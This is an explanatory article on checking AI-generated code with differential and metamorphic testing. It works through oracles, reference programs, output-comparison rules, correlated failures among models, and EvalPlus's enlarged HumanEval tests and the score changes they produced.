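# Differential and metamorphic testing of AI-generated code

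## What behavioural equivalence means and how testing approximates it

Differential testing and metamorphic testing are ways to check a program when nobody has written down the right answer for every input. In differential testing, the tester runs two or more programs on the same inputs and examines any disagreement. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs one program on several related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. Both methods are older than AI code generation; their founding papers date from 1998. They suit AI-written code because a language model can produce a plausible function in seconds, often with only a few example tests to judge it by.

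Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that returns the length of the longest run of identical characters in a string. She gives three examples: `"aabc"` should give 2, `"xyyyz"` should give 3 and `"abc"` should give 1. The model replies with this:

```python
def longest_run(s):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    previous = None
    for ch in s:
        if ch == previous:
            current += 1
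        else:
            best = max(best, current)
            current = 1
        previous = ch
    return best
```

On `"xyyyz"`, `current` reaches 3 over the three y's. The z ends the run, the `else` branch copies the 3 into `best`, and the function correctly returns 3. It also returns the correct answer for the other two examples. On `"abbb"`, the a sets `current` to 1. The first b sets `best` to 1 and restarts `current` at 1, and the next two b's raise `current` to 3. The string then ends, and because the function copies `current` into `best` only when the character changes, it returns 1 instead of 3. The fault appears whenever the last run is longer than all the earlier ones, and none of the three examples ends that way.

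The example is invented, but real ones are similar. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the EvalPlus test generator, shows a ChatGPT function meant to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The function's last line turned the sorted list into a set, which does not keep the order, but the function still passed every test that came with the task.

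### Equivalence, oracles and two kinds of error

The programmer's sentence about the longest run is the specification, a statement of what the program should do. The model's function is the candidate program, meaning the AI-written program under check. A reference program is an implementation that the tester trusts to be correct. A slow one would do here: it looks at every substring, keeps those that repeat a single character, and returns the greatest length among them. Candidate *C* and reference *R* have behavioural equivalence if they give the same observable result on every valid input, or, with *D* for the set of valid inputs:

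$$C(x) = R(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

The tester decides what counts as observable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, includes execution time and even power consumption among the things a tester may observe. A repaired `longest_run` and the slow reference are equivalent if the tester compares only return values, but not if the tester also compares running time.

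Similar wording is a poor guide to equivalence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, with reference solutions. They used BLEU, which measures how much wording two texts share. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

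Testing needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether each output is right. It may be a stored answer, a reference program, a relation between outputs or a person. Barr and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. They compare any oracle with an imagined ground truth that always gives the right answer, which is unavailable in all but the most trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts all correct outputs, but in general no oracle is both.

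For whole programs, the corresponding errors are false acceptance, where a wrong program passes the check, and false rejection, where a correct program fails it. A sound oracle does not prevent false acceptance. The three stored answers for `longest_run` were all correct, but the faulty function passed because none of the tests used an input on which it fails.

False rejection can come from a gap in the specification. If the programmer never specified what should happen with an empty string, the reference might raise an error while the candidate returns 0. The outputs differ, but the candidate has broken no stated rule. Liu and colleagues found such gaps in common benchmarks, where a task description may omit which inputs are allowed or how to handle errors, which can make capable models look incapable.

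### Why a test run can refute equivalence but not establish it

No tool can determine, for every candidate program and every reference, whether the two are equivalent. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem covers any property that concerns what a program computes, as opposed to how its text reads, and that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Computing the same results as the reference is one of these properties.

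No tool can decide equivalence for all programs, because such a tool would solve the halting problem, which has no general solution. The usual textbook argument takes any program A and builds a program T that runs A, ignores the result, and then returns whatever the reference returns. T behaves exactly like the reference if A stops, but never returns anything if A runs for ever. Deciding whether T is equivalent to the reference would therefore also decide whether A stops.

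Rice showed that the theorem holds even if we consider only functions that give a result on every input. He also noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. Proofs of equivalence for limited classes of program are such methods, but Liu and colleagues judged in 2023 that even these were hard to carry out, and that a general verifier for benchmark problems would be much harder.

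For most code, the tester has to search for differences in behaviour. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) defines one goal of this search as finding an input on which two programs produce different outputs, and concludes from undecidability that any such analysis must be unsound or incomplete. One such input is enough to show that the programs are not equivalent, as when the candidate returns 1 on `"abbb"` and the reference returns 3. If no such input has been found, the programs may still differ on the next one, even after a million agreements.

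The exception is when the set of valid inputs is small enough to test in full. There are 475,255 strings of up to four lower-case letters, and an ordinary computer can quickly run both versions of `longest_run` on all of them. If the versions agree on every string, and neither depends on anything except its input, they are equivalent on those strings. But there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of exactly twenty letters, and testing them all at a billion strings a second would take about 600 billion years. When input length is limited, the obstacle is mainly the number of inputs rather than Rice's theorem.

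### Differential testing

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, set out the method after several years of using it on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. A machine can write millions of test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each should print. Several compilers for the same language can stand in for the missing answers: if one gives a different result from the rest, it may have a bug. The procedure has three steps:

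1. Generate an input that is valid for all the programs.
2. Run every program on it.
3. Compare the results, and examine any disagreement, crash or endless loop as a possible fault.

The method uses a great deal of computer time to save human effort. A generated C program that exposed a difference was typically 500 or 600 lines long, more than a developer would want to read. McKeeman's tools shortened it automatically by repeatedly deleting a statement or simplifying a constant and checking that the problem was still there. Usually only a few lines remained, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

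A disagreement between two programs does not show which one is at fault. At Digital, most of the bugs turned out to be in the compilers used for comparison. There may also be no fault at all, since the C Standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two correct compilers can make different ones.

In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample many candidate programs from one model, run them all on the same inputs and select a program from the largest group that behaves alike. They claim that when implementations of one specification behave differently, at least one must contain a bug. This is true only where the specification allows a single result. They are more cautious about agreement, which they treat as a sign that a program is likely to be correct. Agreement doesn't prove correctness, because programs can share a mistake.

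### Metamorphic testing

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed assuming that a program is faulty even after it passes a test, and using the passed test, which testers usually set aside, to construct the next one. One of their examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Their faulty version skips one element too many whenever it moves to the upper half. When it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly returns position 6. The follow-up tests search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, and the program finds neither.

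In that example, the tester knows the right answer to each follow-up test, but the method is more useful when nobody does. Chen, Cheung and Yiu considered a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network, where checking that no shorter path exists is impractical. But if every link can be travelled both ways, the shortest path back must have the same length. The shortest distances from the start to any point along the path and from that point to the end must also add up to the path's length.

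Such a rule is a metamorphic relation: it says how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that T. Y. Chen of the 1998 paper co-wrote, define it as a necessary condition. No correct program can break it, so a violation shows a fault even when nobody can tell which of the outputs is wrong. In three steps:

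1. Choose a source input and run the program on it.
2. Change the input as the relation prescribes, and run the program on this follow-up input.
3. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation, and treat a violation as a fault.

For `longest_run`, one relation is that reversing the string must not change the answer. The faulty function returns 1 for `"abbb"` and 3 for `"bbba"`, so the tester can tell that at least one of these outputs is wrong without knowing the correct answer for either string. The relation can also hold when the output is wrong. The function returns 0 for `"bbb"` because the character never changes, and it returns 0 again for the reversed string because the two strings are identical. Barr and colleagues therefore class metamorphic testing as a way to build partial oracles, which can be used to judge outputs for only some inputs.

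Differential testing compares a program's outputs with those of a second program that does the same job, so the tester doesn't need to know any rule that connects the outputs. Metamorphic testing works without a second program, but someone must state a relation that every correct solution obeys. Chen, Cheung and Yiu acknowledged that this generally takes knowledge of the domain. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) gives the example that negating a number leaves its square unchanged, and points out that one such relation can serve as the oracle for any number of generated tests. A trusted reference is still the stronger oracle where one exists, because it returns 3 on `"bbb"` and exposes the fault immediately.

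### The program and the system that wrote it

Both methods judge programs. Researchers who compare language models want a judgement on the model, and they commonly get one by counting how many of its programs pass. The standard measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all tests for a task. In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues gave the usual estimator together with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks. The model writes *n* programs for each task (200 in their case), *c* of them pass, and

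$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left[\, 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* all fail. If 3 out of 10 programs for a task pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval tasks with one sample per task and 70.2% with a hundred. He and colleagues object that a coding assistant must typically give the user a single program, so a high pass@k for large *k* overstates what the user gets. Recent papers often report pass@1. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses it as its primary metric, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports it on an enlarged version of HumanEval.

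For any *k*, the *c* in the formula counts programs that passed the tests, whether or not they are correct. The original HumanEval averaged 7.7 tests per task, and any incorrect program that passed them was scored as correct.

A pass is better evidence when it comes from held-out tests, which neither the program nor the system that wrote it could access or optimise against. Leaving the tests out of the prompt is not enough if they were published before the model was trained, because the training data may contain them, and it may also contain published solutions. Chen and colleagues wrote their tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which included solutions to many existing problems.

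Whether this program is correct is therefore a separate question from whether the system that wrote it has the skill. A program that a model reproduced from memory may be right on every input, which is enough for someone who only needs the program, but it is little evidence that the model could solve a new task. Similarly, a model that usually gets such tasks right could have written the faulty `longest_run`.

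## Choosing a reference program and a rule for comparing outputs

A differential test requires a reference program and a rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same. A mistake in either can lead a tester to accept incorrect code or reject correct code, however many inputs she tries.

### Where a reference can come from

Benchmarks usually supply a human-written solution for each task. Writing one takes a skilled programmer's time, which the tester hoped to save by having a model write the program, so it is worthwhile mainly when the tester has many candidate programs for the same task. The programmer can also misread the task or make a mistake.

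When a model has rewritten existing code, perhaps to make it faster or to move it to another language, the older version can serve as the reference with almost no extra work. Its bugs then count as correct behavior, so a rewrite that fixes one will produce a mismatch. The older version also can't be used to check features it lacks.

A mature product such as a database, a compiler or a standard library has survived years of use, and the tester only has to connect it to the test. But its developers followed their own specification, which may differ from the task's. Python's built-in `round` turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. If the task says that halves go up, the right answer is 3, and the comparison will reject every correct candidate on that input.

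The tester can also write a brute-force program, which tries every possibility and makes no attempt to be fast. The slow reference for `longest_run` is one example:

```python
def slow_longest_run(s):
    lengths = []
    for i in range(len(s)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(s) + 1):
            if len(set(s[i:j])) == 1:
                lengths.append(j - i)
    return max(lengths)
```

This program keeps no running count, so it can't share the fault in the model's `longest_run`, which fails to save its count at the end of the string. But it is slow on long strings. A string of ten characters has 55 substrings, while one of ten thousand has about 50 million, so the tester has to keep the inputs short and will miss a fault that appears only on long ones. A brute-force program can also be wrong. On the empty string, this one has no lengths to choose from, so `max` raises an error. And if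 the tester has misunderstood the task, she will write the same misunderstanding into the reference.

### Faults in HumanEval's reference solutions

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 (11%) of the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval, even though its tasks are short. Five failed on edge cases such as an empty list or string, ten had wrong logic, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size. The researchers found these defects by writing their own solution to every task and using differential tests to compare it with the original. The tests would have missed any fault that both versions shared, so the true number of defective solutions could be higher.

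One of the ten logic faults is in task 124, which asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. In a month with 30 days, the function should reject any day below 1 or above 30. The reference used this condition to decide when to reject:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition means "either the month has 30 days and the day is below 1, or the day is above 30". The part after `or` applies to every month, so the function rejects 12-31-1999 and the 31st of any other month. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix this.

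None of HumanEval's original tests exposed this fault, so it did little harm while those were the only tests. But a tester who generates thousands of dates and uses this function's output as the expected answer will reject every correct candidate at the first date that falls on a 31st, and may accept a candidate with the same missing brackets. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the reference solutions when they enlarged the test set.

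In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mistakes change scores. They wrote a set of Python tasks, and a team member who had not written them tried to break each reference and its tests. Of the 138 tasks with detailed records, 7 had references that failed or contradicted their own tests, and 28 had tests for behaviour that the description did not mention. After repairing the tasks, the team regraded 1,890 stored programs, and 170 verdicts (9%) changed, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

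After the audit, which corrected references and strengthened tests, the overall pass rate barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models under the standard prompt doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. The errors had nearly cancelled out in the overall average, but not in individual models' pass rates. Some of the change came from the stronger tests rather than the corrected references.

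### Agreement among AI-written candidates

A tester with no reference can use the majority's behaviour among several AI-written programs as the oracle, as He and colleagues do, at the cost of extra model calls and computing time. They evaluated their method on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. It has five steps:

1. Generate 18 candidates for the task. The simplest way is to sample the model 18 times with the same prompt; another is to reword the prompt in 18 ways.
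2. Choose one candidate and fuzz it for a minute, which means running it on a stream of automatically generated inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code.
3. Run all the candidates on the saved inputs.
4. For each pair of candidates, calculate the share of inputs on which they behave differently. Two programs that differ on 30 of 200 inputs are at a distance of 0.15.
5. Use these distances to divide the candidates into two groups, and return the most central program of the larger group.

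The method improved every model's results in the trial, by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points. With repeated sampling, GPT-4o mini rose from 40.9% of tasks solved to 54.4%, and the stronger GPT-5 nano from 88.5% to 91.2%. Most of the benefit came from the first few extra candidates. GPT-4.1 nano solved 47.4% of tasks with one candidate, 51.9% with four and 54.4% with eighteen.

The same results show how often a majority can be wrong. For GPT-4.1 nano, the larger group held at least 60% of the candidates on 489 of the 511 tasks, but the chosen program was right on only about 278. The method therefore chose a wrong program from a clear majority on at least 211 tasks. Group size somewhat overstates the agreement, because programs in the same group may behave differently.

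He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can confidently select a wrong program when most candidates share a misconception or when the specification is ambiguous. They maintain that most candidates are right on the vast majority of tasks. Their scores fit that claim for GPT-5 nano but hardly for GPT-4.1 nano.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Agreement would be strong evidence that an output is correct if programs failed independently. Suppose each of three programs is wrong on one input in a hundred. If their failures are independent, two or more will be wrong on the same input only about 3 times in 10,000. If all three have the same fault, the majority will be wrong once in a hundred, the same rate as a single program.

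In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already using pairs of such programs in aircraft and railway signalling. Some advocates argued that these pairs also made testing easier, because a tester could run both programs on many inputs and assume that the output was right whenever the two matched.

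In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the trial. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values with those of a separate reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

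Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. For example, more than one student had overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

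In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which can use tools and correct their own work. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

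Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through the points has a radius of 13. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

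Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that voting is useful in practice. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good programs outvote it. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed the isolated errors but left the shared ones, which make agreement unreliable as an oracle.

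Models can also misinterpret a task in the same way. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave 865 programming tasks to six models and found 114 that all six failed. One was HumanEval's task 132, in which a function must report whether a string of square brackets contains a valid subsequence with one pair inside another. All six models treated this as the familiar problem of checking balanced brackets, and their programs returned True as soon as they detected any nesting. On `[[]`, such a program can wrongly return True because it finds a pair inside an outer bracket that never closes. A tester who compared the six models' answers would have found them agreeing on the wrong one.

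Using better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Studies outside programming have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These figures don't apply directly to code, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

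A tester also can't judge independence by how different the programs look. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore treats differences in how programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs.

Tests are even less independent if a model sees the candidate before writing them. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models on three benchmarks. They excluded programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then asked the models to write new tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and the reference passed it.

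Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the faulty code came earlier in the same conversation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not eliminate the difference, and neither the number of tests nor their code coverage explained it. Konstantinou and colleagues think the likely cause is the quality of the expected outputs, because a model that has seen faulty code may write down what the code does instead of what it should do.

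A tester who wants a model to write the reference or the expected outputs should give it the task description in a fresh session, without the candidate. Tests written this way still missed three-quarters of the faults in this study, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard ones.

### Rules for comparing outputs

Even with a correct reference, the tester has to decide which differences matter. Liu and colleagues require an exact match by default, but what counts as exact depends on the language. In Python, `1` equals both `1.0` and `True`, while the list `[1, 2]` does not equal the tuple `(1, 2)`. If the task specifies a type, the tester should check the output's type separately.

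He and colleagues ignore trailing spaces and differences in line endings. They also convert every other kind of result to text, which removes the difference between the number 23 and the text "23". That difference can affect whether code passes a test. In one LiveCodeBench task that Sharifloo and colleagues examined, models failed because they returned bare digits when the tests required quotation marks around the answer.

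**Numbers.** Computers round fractional numbers, so `0.1 + 0.2` does not exactly equal `0.3` in Python, and the tester needs a tolerance. If *c* is the candidate's output and *r* the reference's, a common rule accepts the candidate when

$$|c - r| \le \max(a,\; b\,|r|)$$

Here *a* is the absolute tolerance, a fixed margin, and *b* is the relative tolerance, a margin proportional to the answer. Liu and colleagues use an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ unless the HumanEval task specifies a different one.

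That margin is far too loose for some tasks. Suppose the task is to convert the wavelength of visible light from nanometres to metres. A function that ignores its input and always returns 0 passes every test under the absolute tolerance, but fails every test under a relative tolerance of the same size:

| Input | Correct output (m) | Error if the output is 0 | Absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
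|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 nm | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Accepts | Rejects (margin 4.0 × 10⁻¹³) |
| 550 nm | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Accepts | Rejects (margin 5.5 × 10⁻¹³) |
| 700 nm | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Accepts | Rejects (margin 7.0 × 10⁻¹³) |

An absolute tolerance suited to small numbers is too strict for large ones. Near 10¹², neighbouring numbers in the usual 64-bit format are about 0.0001 apart, so a harmless difference in the last digit can make the test reject a correct answer. A relative tolerance scales with the size of the answer but allows no error when the reference returns 0. Python's value for the sine of π is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which a purely relative rule would reject if the reference returned 0. The tester usually needs both tolerances, with the absolute one well below the smallest answer that matters. She can easily check her choice by running the comparison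 on a function that always returns 0.

A tolerance inside the programs can also cause trouble. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision, so that rounding differences would not look like failures. Four programmers applied it to the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by only 0.0000005, so two different angles can count as equal.

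If a program returns a collection whose order doesn't matter, the tester can sort both outputs before comparing them. Converting them to sets is riskier, because `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 2]` become the same set. If the task requires an order, ignoring it hides faults. The ChatGPT function that converted its sorted list to a set would pass such a comparison.

If the specification requires a `ValueError` for bad input, the tester should compare the type of error but usually not the wording of the message. She should also record errors separately from ordinary outputs, because a test script that stores `None` after every crash will accept a candidate that crashes wherever the reference returns `None`.

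Liu and colleagues allow a candidate four times the reference's running time on each test, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer. With a slow brute-force reference, this limit would let very slow candidates through, so the tester should set a fixed limit instead. A timeout doesn't show whether the candidate is slow or stuck in an endless loop.

Two correct programs that shuffle a list will usually return different orders. Giving both the same random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, helps only if they use the sequence in the same way. Otherwise, the tester can check that each output contains the same items as the input and, over many runs, that no order appears too often. He and colleagues admit that their method treats random variation as a difference in behaviour, so it may reject correct programs. The tester can find many such cases by running the reference program twice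 on each input. If the comparison rule treats the two outputs as different, it is too strict.

**Several right answers.** Some tasks have more than one correct output even without randomness. Suppose a function must return the positions of any two numbers that add up to a target. For the list `[1, 4, 2, 3]` and the target 5, positions 0 and 1 are correct, and so are positions 2 and 3. The tester needs a checker program, which tests whether an answer meets the requirements:

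```python
def check(numbers, target, answer, reference_answer):
    if answer is None:
        return reference_answer is None
    i, j = answer
    return (0 <= i < len(numbers) and 0 <= j < len(numbers)
            and i != j and numbers[i] + numbers[j] == target)
```

The checker uses the reference only when the candidate's output indicates that no pair exists. A checker can contain faults too. Without `i != j`, this one would accept position 0 twice for the list `[5, 1]` and the target 10.

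### Settling a disagreement

Since a disagreement may come from the candidate, the reference, the input or the specification, the tester should investigate before counting it as a failure:

1. Run both programs again on the same input. If either result changes, deal with the randomness first. Then shorten the input for as long as the disagreement remains.
2. Check whether the difference matters under the task's requirements, or whether the comparison rule is too strict.
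3. Check the input against the input contract, the condition that an input must meet to be valid for the task. Liu and colleagues write contracts as short lines of code, such as a requirement that *n* be greater than 0.
4. Work out the right answer from the specification, preferably before looking at either output.

The result determines what to do next:

| Finding | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
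| The candidate is wrong | `longest_run("abbb")` returns 1 instead of 3 | Record the fault and keep the input as a test |
| The reference is wrong | The date validator rejects 12-31-1999 | Repair the reference and regrade every candidate |
| The input is invalid | A number where the task requires a string | Discard the input and add the missing condition to the contract |
| The specification is ambiguous | An empty string, when the task doesn't mention one | Clarify the specification, or accept every reasonable reading |

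Both programs may also be wrong, in different ways, so showing that one is wrong does not clear the other.

Ambiguity is the hardest finding to establish because each reading can seem obvious to the person who holds it. In one task from Sharifloo and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two special addresses in a computer network, as programmers normally do, while Llama 3.3 included every address, as the prompt literally asked. The tests accepted only the literal reading. Ron and colleagues found a subtler case, in which the specification left unclear which of two angles to compare with a limit. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results in borderline cases when computed with limited precision.

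Siddeeq and colleagues had the task's author and the auditor discuss each dispute, and passed unresolved ones to a colleague who had done neither job. A tester working alone can at least write down her reading of the specification before she learns which program agrees with it.

This procedure starts only when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they would not have noticed a fault common to all their programs, including the reference. To look for shared faults, the tester also has to work out by hand some of the answers on which the programs agree, starting with edge cases and the parts of the specification that are easiest to misread.

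## Generating unseen inputs, and what they revealed about HumanEval solutions

With a reference program, a tester doesn't have to work out the right answer to each test by hand. The main difficulty is then finding inputs on which a wrong program behaves differently from the reference. HumanEval had only a handful of inputs per task, so Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to add many more and see how many of the programs that passed the original tests would still pass.

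### How EvalPlus generates inputs

Liu and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for test inputs. Each prompt contained the task's reference solution, a few existing test inputs as examples, and an instruction to write difficult or interesting ones. Three prompts per task produced about 30 inputs, which served as seeds for generating the rest. ChatGPT didn't have to write the expected outputs, because those came from running the reference solution.

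A language model is useful here because it can respect conditions that a mechanical generator knows nothing about. If a task requires a palindrome, a word that reads the same in both directions, only one random seven-letter string in 17,576 will do, whereas ChatGPT can simply write some palindromes. But asking a model for hundreds of inputs per task is slow and expensive. EvalPlus therefore makes most of its inputs by input mutation, which means making a new test input by a small change to an existing one:

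1. Put the seeds in a pool.
2. Pick an input from the pool at random and change it slightly, in a way that suits its data type.
3. Check the new input against the task's input contract, and discard it if it breaks the contract.
4. Otherwise add it to the pool, and go back to step 2.

Liu and colleagues aimed for 1,000 new inputs per task and allowed an hour to produce them. The changes depend on the type:

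| Type of input | Possible changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Add or subtract 1 | `7` becomes `8` |
| True or false | Choose again at random | `True` becomes `False` |
| String | Remove, repeat or alter a part | `"abc"` becomes `"abcc"` |
| List | Remove or repeat an item; insert an altered item or put it in place of another | `[3, 2]` becomes `[3, 2, 4]` |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, alter a value, or add an entry with an altered key and value | `{"a": 1}` becomes `{"a": 2}` |

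These changes preserve the input's type, so a function that expects a list of numbers still receives one. Even a small change can expose a bug. The faulty `longest_run` passes all three of the programmer's examples, but if the last letter of `"abc"` is repeated to give `"abcc"`, it returns 1 instead of 2. If the last letter of `"xyyyz"` is removed to give `"xyyy"`, it returns 1 instead of 3.

The method still depends on good seeds. Each step changes a number by one, so a fault that appears only above 10,000 will stay hidden if every seed is small. New inputs join the pool and can be changed again, but a thousand steps could raise a 5 to at most 1,005.

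Without a contract, the generator could subtract 1 from 1 and pass 0 to a function that the task defines only for positive numbers. The reference's output would then be meaningless, and a mismatch would be a false rejection. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks. They point out that a tester can also put the contract in the prompt to specify the valid inputs. But contracts are easy to get wrong. The EvalPlus release notes list corrections to contracts, inputs or references in several successive versions. Task 32, which asks for a point where a polynomial equals zero, appears in three of them.

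The last step is an ordinary differential test against the references that Liu and colleagues had rewritten.

### Why a wrong program passed task 58

Task 58 is the one in which ChatGPT's function sorted the common elements of two lists and then lost the order by turning them into a set. The function amounts to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
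    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

HumanEval's inputs included `[5, 3, 2, 8]` with `[3, 2]`, and `[4, 3, 2, 8]` with `[3, 2, 4]`. The function returned `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, both correct.

The function was right by luck. Standard Python stores a very small set in a table with eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by 8. When the program turns the set back into a list, the numbers come out in slot order, so the numbers 0 to 7 come out sorted even if the program never sorts them. One of EvalPlus's inputs was `[6, 8, 1]` for both lists. The 8 has remainder 0 and goes into the first slot, so the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

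A mutation can easily produce such an input, partly because EvalPlus also saves and reuses fragments of earlier inputs. If the pool contains the lists `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]` as one input, copying the 8 from the first into the second makes the common elements 2, 3 and 8, and the function returns `[8, 2, 3]`.

### How the scores changed in 2023

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, compared with 9.6 before. The median rose from 7 to 982.5. (Liu and colleagues' count is higher than the 7.7 given by HumanEval's authors because four tasks compare the candidate with a reference on random inputs, which adds more than 100 tests to each.)

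Liu and colleagues then graded programs from 26 models on both sets. The table shows results for four of the models with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text and so writes one fixed program per task. The last column gives the difference between the two scores as a number of programs.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Programs that passed only the original tests |
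|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |

Of the 145 GPT-4 programs that passed HumanEval's tests, about one in seven failed the larger set. The extra tests caught wrong programs on both easy and hard tasks. The models had the most trouble with tasks that combine several conditions or have special cases, such as negative numbers when checking for primes.

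Some of the new rejections may have been wrong, since a strict time limit or a gap in a contract can cause a correct program to fail. The effect on GPT-4's score appears to have been small. EvalPlus later raised the minimum time limit from 200 milliseconds to one second and corrected more tasks, and its documentation lists a GPT-4 run that scored 76.8%, one more task solved than in the paper.

The paper's abstract reports that pass@k fell by "up-to 19.3-28.9%". These are the largest relative falls for any model, not averages or percentage points. The first is for pass@1 with sampled programs and the second is for pass@100. With greedy decoding, the largest relative fall was 23.1%, for an open model called InCoder, whose score fell 3.7 percentage points, from 15.9% to 12.2%. GPT-4 lost 12.2 points, but its relative fall was about 14%.

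Liu and colleagues also emphasise that the order of the models changed. The openly available models WizardCoder and Phind were no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. However, WizardCoder's lead was only two tasks out of 164. When the researchers instead sampled 200 programs per task, WizardCoder stayed behind ChatGPT on HumanEval+, with a pass@1 of 54.5% against 62.5%, and Phind was ahead of ChatGPT on both benchmarks. The evidence that weak tests inflate scores is much stronger than the evidence that they misranked these models.

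### MBPP+ and newer models

EvalPlus later added tests to MBPP in the same way. MBPP has 974 short Python tasks written by crowd workers, with three tests each. The resulting MBPP+ covers only some of these tasks but has 35 times as many tests as the original. In early leaderboard data from EvalPlus, GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.5% with MBPP's own tests and 70.7% with the additional ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 82.5% to 69.7%.

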